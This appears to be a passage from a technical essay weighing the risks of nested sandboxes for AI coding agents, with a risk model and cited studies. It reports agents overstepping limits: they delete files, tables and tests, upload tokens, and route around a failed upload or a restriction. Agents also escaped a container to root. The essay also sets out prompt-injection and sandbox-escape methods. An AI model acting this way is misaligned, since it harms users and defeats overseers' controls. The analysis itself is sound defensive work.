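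*OpenAI generates 948 root exploits on Linux for US$ 1.2 million* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports that the agents flagged 2,308 possible flaws, reproduced 1,724 of them in isolated virtual machines, and then built 1,169 working exploits. After accounting for variants, OpenAI counted 948 distinct flaws, at an average cost of $1,279 each. The virtual machines ran a standard distribution with its protections turned on. *OpenAI Just Found Nearly 1,000 Ways To Gain Root Access In Linux* (Leong, 2026) reports that these included kernel defences against memory attacks.

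These results are much stronger evidence than a list of CVEs, because the agents showed that each flaw led to root access. They are also sobering when compared with Edera's 40-odd flaws in five years.

Neither the total of 948 nor Radar Digital's account separates flaws that need user namespaces from flaws that don't. The split also depends on the distribution's settings. If an ordinary user on the test machines could create user namespaces, as on Debian, the agents were free to use every flaw that depends on them. If the machines enforced a restriction like Ubuntu's, many of those flaws would have been harder to exploit, and more of the 948 would be flaws that no restriction on user namespaces can stop.

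OpenAI's audit also covered only selected parts of the kernel. Spider's Web's *AI zrobiła audyt Linuksa. Znalazła 948 dziur* (2026) reports that one group of agents first picked 5,034 targets, containing about 2.8 million lines of code or 7% of the kernel, partly by whether a user with few privileges could reach the code. This is a sensible way to find escalation flaws, but it means that multiplying 948 by fourteen wouldn't give a valid estimate for the whole kernel. The remaining 93% includes a great deal of code that such a user can't reach, such as drivers for hardware the machine doesn't have.

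The number of flaws found also depends on the effort put into looking for them. Earlier in 2026, according to Anti Abuse, OpenAI reported 24 exploits for local privilege escalation in Linux. In July, a run with its GPT-5.6 Sol model found 166 for $513,690, or about $3,100 each. The October run found almost six times as many at less than half the price per flaw, even though kernel developers had spent three more months fixing flaws. The count rose because a better model with a larger budget found more of the flaws that were already there, not because Linux had become six times more dangerous. The nf_tables count rose in the same way when researchers turned to that code.

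The audit helps defenders as long as the fixes arrive before attackers find the same flaws. Radar Digital reports that by the end of the ten days of running and analysis, the kernel had fixes for 61 of the flaws, with 43 more in preparation and 299 under public discussion. Human reviewers still had to check the patches. Each fix then has to go from the kernel's developers to the distributions, and then to individual machines. For Copy Fail, this took more than four weeks for many users.

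### How much a closed door is worth

Blocking user namespaces stops only the flaws that need them, so the benefit shrinks as the attacker has more flaws to try. Suppose, for illustration, that Google's old figure still holds and 44% of usable flaws need user namespaces. An attacker with one randomly chosen flaw would then fail 44% of the time. An attacker with three would fail only if all three needed user namespaces, which would happen about 9% of the time. With five, the chance would be below 2%.

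Someone who copies a single published exploit into a hostile package is therefore much easier to stop than someone with a private collection. At OpenAI's average cost, five flaws would come to about $6,400. That figure doesn't apply to an ordinary criminal today, because OpenAI hasn't released the model and its run was large enough to spread the cost. But an attacker doesn't need new flaws if the machine is missing fixes for old ones.

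If 44% of the 948 flaws in OpenAI's total were blocked, 531 would still work for an ordinary user on the host. Even if 90% needed user namespaces, about 95 would remain. The best argument for Debian's position is that no user namespace setting can make up for an unpatched kernel.

Allowing user namespaces increases the danger proportionally more in a container than on the host, because Docker's default settings already block many operations that an ordinary host user could perform. Suppose that 44 of 100 flaws need user namespaces, and that Docker's other restrictions block 20 of the remaining 56. An attacker in the default container can then use 36 flaws. If the developer allows user namespaces and changes nothing else, the attacker can use 80, more than twice as many. On the host, allowing them would raise the number from 56 to 100, which is less than double. These numbers are invented,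 but the effect doesn't depend on them. The more the outer sandbox blocks by other means, the larger the share of the remaining danger that comes from user namespaces.

Some of those 80 flaws would lead only to root inside the container, as in the OpenShift test, and others would need a kernel module that the host doesn't have. Prompt updates remove flaws from both groups. Between the publication of a flaw and the update, though, the developer depends on her container's settings. A default container would have blocked access to OVSwrap in late July, but it would have given her no protection against Copy Fail in late April.

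## When the inner layer is worth its cost

The developer loosens her container so that the inner sandbox can protect things, such as her token, that an install script can steal without exploiting a kernel flaw. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how common such harms are, how many of them the inner sandbox stops, and how much worse it would be for an attacker to take over the whole laptop.

### Harms that need no kernel flaw

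Prasakis distinguishes two boundaries around an agent's sandbox. One protects the host from the programs inside. The other, between the sandbox and the internet, protects the data inside from theft and protects outsiders from the agent. A default container protects the host fairly well but does little at the second boundary, because any program in the container can normally read its files and open network connections.

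Keys are the most obvious target. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) names credentials readable by the agent and all its subprocesses as one of the main causes of recent incidents with coding agents. It cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, 88% of which need credentials. More than half rely on fixed keys or tokens, which generally work for anyone who has them. Another survey it cites found 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub, 2,117 of them still valid. If some people publish these files by accident, many more must have them on their own machines.

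Agents also damage files and systems when no attacker is involved. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) gives the example of a user who casually asks an agent to clean up a directory of five files. Two are junk, but another is an old backup of the user's credentials, which an overeager agent deletes. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) defines such behaviour as going materially beyond what a reasonable user would think she had authorized. Deleting a failing test to finish a task also counts.

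Anthropic keeps an internal log of such incidents. In one, the model misread an instruction and deleted branches from a remote repository. In others it uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster and tried to change the structure of a production database.

*The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes a similar near miss. Three developers on one team had turned off approval prompts, and their environments held credentials for production databases. Two of the agents deleted tables in those databases. Both were temporary tables that the developers meant to rebuild, so nothing was lost, but none of the controls could have distinguished a temporary table from an important one.

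Data can also leave through a well-meant workaround. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that when an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, but an automated check stopped it. Some actions did reach outsiders. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website or worked around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee. Anthropic judged the impact minimal.

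### How often agents cause them

Nobody has published a rate for ordinary use that an operator could adopt as is. The available figures come from sessions that someone had already selected or from deliberate attacks.

In auto mode, a classifier reviews each tool call in place of the user. Anthropic's article on the feature covers sessions from May and June 2026 that the company's safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions where users approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained a severe harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. An action counted as severe if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a production database. Flagged sessions are presumably much worse than average, so the rate for all sessions should be well below 6.3%.

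How often attacks succeed varies widely with the model and with where the hostile text comes from. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. With no safeguard beyond the model itself, the attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time on average against Anthropic's latest models and 19.03% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* (2026) found that agents carried out 67.2% of the data-stealing commands planted in skill files. An agent is supposed to follow its skill files, so it has less reason to reject commands in them than commands on a web page.

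None of these rates applies to the developer's install script. The agent runs the script as a normal part of installing the package, so no one has to persuade the model of anything.

Human approval doesn't replace a sandbox either. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic's vendor swapped one prompt for a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers did even worse after fifty prompts, which fits the idea that people stop reading the prompts. However, the study tested Anthropic's own product, and the testers weren't working on their own projects.

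### How many a command sandbox stops

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), published when the company introduced its command sandbox, argued that the sandbox had to restrict both files and the network. A hijacked agent could send out the user's keys if the network were unrestricted, and with unrestricted file access it could escape the sandbox and regain network access.

There is very good evidence that bubblewrap prevents unwanted changes to files. *ParseGap* (2026) tested the sandbox of Codex in its usual mode, which lets commands write only to the project. None of 968 attack cases changed a file outside the project, all eight attempts to change Git's records failed, and all 20 ordinary writes succeeded. These results apply only to commands that run in the sandbox.

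In *Names Are Not Objects*, Commey (2026) tested a much wider range of attacks and got a less favourable result. He scripted 74 attacks on a Mac and ran them against a list of permitted commands, files and hosts, of the kind agents use by default. The list blocked 8. Adding a command sandbox modelled on those of deployed agents raised this to 18. When he replayed the mechanisms of ten publicly disclosed incidents, the sandbox stopped four.

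The sandbox failed mostly because it covered too little. It let commands read any file, and it confined only the commands, not the agent process. Eight attacks left a file in the project for another program to run later, and all eight succeeded because that program ran outside the sandbox. The network attacks succeeded as often with the sandbox as without it.

Commey's count doesn't measure how often attacks succeed in practice, because he chose the attacks to test his own, stricter design. Eleven of them target approvals and request signing, which a command sandbox doesn't handle. The sandbox did better against the 36 attacks that targeted files or ran through programs, cutting the number that succeeded from 29 to 19.

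Even with a perfect limit on destinations, a command can hide a secret in a message to an approved address. Singh and Srinivasa (2026), in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, write that "destination authorization is not payload authorization". In a small follow-up, they checked the exact content of each upload, which blocked both attacks but also rejected two harmless uploads with slightly different formatting. A more tolerant check blocked both attacks and allowed both harmless uploads. This kind of check works for a status report with a known format but hardly works for source code.

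### A simple model of the exchange

Whether the inner layer is worthwhile depends on whether its benefit inside the container outweighs the danger it adds to the host. The model below compares the two using invented numbers. It adds up the chances and ignores the overlap when an attacker could use more than one flaw, so it is valid only when the chances are small. All the chances cover the same period, such as a year of use.

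- **k** is the chance that hostile code has a usable flaw in kernel code that it could reach anyway.
- **d** is the chance that it has one in the kernel code that the inner layer opens.
- **s** is the share of k that the inner layer filters away from the commands it confines.
- **r** is the share of d that confined commands can still reach.
- **u** is the share of hostile code that runs outside the inner layer.

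Without the inner layer, the risk of an escape to the host is k. With it, the risk is:

(1 − u)[(1 − s)k + rd] + u(k + d)

The expression in square brackets is the risk from a confined command, which can no longer reach some of the old kernel code but may be able to reach some of the new. Code outside the inner layer can reach everything the operator has opened, without any filtering, so its risk is k + d.

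Copy Fail illustrates s. Bugcrowd, a company that runs bug-bounty programmes, advised operators who couldn't patch quickly to block the faulty cryptographic interface, partly with a seccomp filter. Few commands need that interface. Other flaws are harder to filter. In September, The Hacker News' *Exploit Released for Unpatched Ubuntu Linux Flaw Enabling Host-Root Container Escape* (2026) reported a flaw in the kernel's local sockets that had a public exploit but no fix in Ubuntu 26.04. So many programs use local sockets that an inner filter would usually have to leave them open.

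Suppose k is 2%, d is 3% and s is 0.25. Suppose also that the inner layer cuts the chance of serious harm inside the container from 10% to 2%. That reduction of eight percentage points can then be weighed against any increase in the risk of escape.

| Inner layer | r | u | Risk of escape | Pays unless an escape costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 2.0% | – |
| Commands reach all the opened code | 1 | 0 | 4.5% | 3.2 times the harm inside |
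| The same, with a fifth of hostile code outside | 1 | 0.2 | 4.6% | 3.1 times |
| Commands reach none of the opened code | 0 | 0 | 1.5% | Always pays |
| The same, with a fifth of hostile code outside | 0 | 0.2 | 2.2% | 40 times |

Each threshold is the reduction in harm inside divided by the added escape risk. In the last row, the layer adds 0.2 points of escape risk and removes eight points of harm inside, so it is worth adding unless an escape is more than 40 times as bad as the harm inside. In the 4.5% row, it removes the same eight points but adds 2.5 points of escape risk, so the threshold is 3.2.

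Judged on escape risk alone, even the tight inner layer in the last row is not worth adding, because the risk is 2.2% with it and 2% without it. With r at zero, the layer breaks even when u equals sk/(sk + d), which here is 0.5/3.5, or about 0.14. If more than one in seven pieces of hostile code runs outside the inner sandbox, adding the layer weakens the container's kernel boundary. If the inner layer filters nothing, s is zero, and adding it weakens the boundary whenever any hostile code runs outside it.

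The rows also suggest which weakness to fix first. When a fifth of hostile code runs outside the inner sandbox, stopping confined commands from creating further user namespaces lowers the risk from 4.6% to 2.2%. Moving the stray code inside but still letting commands create namespaces lowers it by only 0.1 percentage points. The order reverses once r is zero, because u is then the only thing keeping the risk above 1.5%.

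An inner layer that needs no user namespaces, such as one built from Landlock and seccomp filters, has a d of zero. With a fifth of hostile code outside it, the risk would be 1.6%. The risk can't rise above k, so if such a layer prevents the same harms as one that needs user namespaces, it is the better choice at any value of u.

### Which numbers matter most

The assumed cut from 10% to 2% is generous. With u at 0.2, code outside the inner layer would account for the remaining 2%, so the sandbox would have to stop all other harm. Commey's command sandbox stopped 10 of the 66 attacks that had got past the list of permitted actions. If real harms fell in that proportion, from 10% to about 8.5%, the threshold would drop from 40 to 7.5 in the last row and to 0.6 in the 4.5% row. At 0.6, the layer would do more harm than good even if a takeover of the laptop were no worse than a stolen token.

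The right figure is probably somewhere in between. A sandbox that hides the token and limits the network should do better than Commey's did against an install script, because the script runs entirely as a confined command. It should do much worse against attacks that go through the agent's own tools.

Other defences can also leave less harm for the inner sandbox to prevent. The developer can keep her token outside the container, or a classifier can block most dangerous commands, and neither measure exposes any kernel code. But a classifier that reviews tool calls gets little evidence of danger when the call is an ordinary installation and the danger is in the package's script. After improvements, Anthropic's classifier still missed 7% of synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company. Anthropic describes the classifier as a control on single actions, not an isolation boundary.

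The value of u is the hardest to estimate. It includes hostile code in MCP servers and hooks, which run outside Claude Code's command sandbox. It should also include code that starts inside the sandbox and gets out later through a file in the project. Commey cites a series of seven sandbox escapes, most of which worked this way and never broke the sandbox itself. An attacker could push u above one in seven without much difficulty, so an operator who wants to keep it lower has to protect the files that the agent's other parts execute.

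She could also put the agent process itself in a sandbox, as Commey's system does. Programs inside can act on files or the network only through a broker, which checks each request. Only 2 of the 74 attacks succeeded, and the broker held another 14 for a person to review. But the sandbox also hindered the agent, which completed 43 of 46 single operations and only 4 of 7 longer workflows. Commey has built the system for macOS but not Linux, and his threat model excludes kernel escapes, so the test doesn't measure k or d.

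### A laptop with no container

If the developer runs her agent directly on her laptop, there is no container to loosen. On Debian's default settings, any program can already create user namespaces, so the kernel code behind them is already part of k. Bubblewrap exposes no more of the kernel, so d is zero. On Ubuntu with a narrow exemption for bubblewrap, d is small.

The benefit is also largest here. Without the sandbox, the install script has all of her access, including her private files and browser sessions. An attacker who becomes root can do more, such as hide better or reach other users' files, but on a laptop with one user, the script could already reach the most valuable things. An escape to root might do twice as much harm as the script could do with her access alone, but hardly 40 times as much. The inner sandbox is therefore worthwhile even on the pessimistic row of the table,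 where the threshold is 3.2.

The agent's other parts still have her full access, though. Commey found that 56 of 74 attacks succeeded in almost exactly this arrangement.

### A shared container host

When many people's containers run on one kernel, an escape exposes all of them. If each holds about as much of value as the developer's, the harm from an escape is roughly the number of containers times the harm inside one. The inner layer then breaks even at about 40 containers in the last row of the table, and at three or four in the row where commands keep their namespaces. A hosting company may have hundreds on a machine, so it shouldn't open user namespaces for an inner sandbox.

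The company's k is also a serious worry. After Copy Fail, Bugcrowd advised operators to move shared Kubernetes clusters and sandboxes for AI-written code to microVMs or gVisor.

Red Hat's *Fragnesia and friends* gives a concrete reason to keep the outer layer strict. It tested a container escape on OpenShift, using a looser setting that many companies use for old applications. The escape failed because SELinux, a security module like AppArmor, blocked the namespace operations the attack needed next. An operator who had relaxed those rules for bubblewrap might have removed the protection that stopped the attack.

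An inner layer can still be worthwhile on such a host if it only removes access. Each customer's token is as easy to steal as the developer's, and running the install script in a Landlock sandbox protects the token without exposing other customers.

### gVisor

Inside gVisor, the Sentry provides the user namespaces, so an attacker needs a further flaw in Linux to reach the host. *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026), a comparison of products for running AI-written code, reports that the Sentry made 33 different kinds of system call to the host's kernel in a light test and 41 in a heavier one with data-analysis software. Those calls are a small part of the kernel's interface, although even a common call can trigger a flaw there.

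Suppose k and d now describe flaws in the Sentry, with the same values as before, and one in twenty attackers who take over the Sentry can also break through to the host. Bubblewrap's option to block further user namespaces has failed in gVisor, so the pessimistic row with r at 1 applies. The added escape risk falls from 2.5 points to 0.125, and the threshold rises from 3.2 to 64. If the option worked, the last row's threshold would rise from 40 to 800.

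So an inner sandbox is usually worth having in gVisor if there is something inside to protect. The one-in-twenty figure is a guess, like the others, but the conclusion for a single developer would hold even at one in five, where the threshold would still be 16.

The calculation leaves out the risk to the agent's own data. The whole 2.5 points still count against that data, because anyone who takes over the Sentry can read everything in it. If the harm inside falls from 10% to 2%, the reduction outweighs the 2.5 points. If the reduction is only the 1.5 points that Commey's attacks suggest, bubblewrap could expose more of the agent's data than it protects.

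### One microVM per task

A separate microVM for each task gives the install script a guest kernel to attack, so in the model it is much like gVisor. But the script can reach less if the operator creates the microVM with only that task's files, leaves the token on the host and deletes everything afterwards, so the inner sandbox has little left to protect.

If the chance of harm inside is now 1% and an inner sandbox would cut it to 0.2%, the pessimistic threshold falls from 64 to 6.4, still assuming that one attacker in twenty gets from the guest's kernel to the host. The threshold is lower because the inner layer prevents less harm, though it is no more dangerous than before. It may not be worth adding on a company's shared machine, and on the developer's laptop the decision is close.

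When each task gets its own microVM, the value of an inner sandbox depends on what counts as a task. If a task is a single command, an inner sandbox is nearly pointless. If a task is an agent session lasting several hours, an install script shares the guest with the source code, the agent's configuration and whatever the agent has fetched so far, much as it would in a container, so an inner layer around the script makes sense.

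### How the attacker's skill changes the answer

When the harm comes from an agent's own mistake, k and d hardly matter. An agent that deletes the wrong directory isn't trying to reach the host. Operators who mainly fear mistakes should therefore readily accept an inner sandbox, even if the outer container has to be somewhat looser.

The same is largely true of an attacker who copies a published exploit into a package. If the operator installs fixes promptly, both k and d are small for this attacker. The package runs as an ordinary command, so u is low.

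An attacker who knows that the developer's container is loose can aim to run code outside the inner sandbox, for example by taking over the package behind one of her MCP servers. The model doesn't account for this because it treats u as a fixed share, as if hostile code landed inside or outside it by chance. For this attacker u is 1, and the risk is k + d, or 5% with the numbers above. No improvement to the inner sandbox reduces that risk, so the operator has to judge the loosened container against targeted attacks as if the inner layer weren't there.

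If the attacker is more skilled still, k and d become too large for the formula, and the exact chances are needed. Suppose code outside the inner layer has a 50% chance of finding a usable flaw in the old kernel code and an independent 50% chance of finding one in the newly opened code. Loosening the container then raises its chance of escape from 50% to 75%. If both chances are 90%, loosening raises it from 90% to 99%. The increase is only 9 points, compared with 25, because the attacker would nearly always have escaped anyway. The inner sandbox is also almost useless in this case, since control of the kernel defeats it. Against an attacker this skilled, the container's settings matter less than moving the agent to another kernel or machine.

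Attackers like that were once rare enough for most developers to ignore. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reviews a benchmark that plants known kinds of weakness in containers, including kernel flaws and bad settings, and reports that capable models can find and exploit them. In July 2026, agents OpenAI was running used a publicly known kernel flaw to escape a container and gain root access to a machine in the company's own systems. OpenAI now requires virtual-machine sandboxes for high-risk code.

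An agent with those skills may mean no harm and still try to escape the container when a task gets difficult. It is also already inside the container, often acting through the part of the agent software that no command sandbox covers. An operator who lets a highly capable model work unattended should therefore set u close to 1 when deciding whether to allow user namespaces, even if every package she installs is clean.
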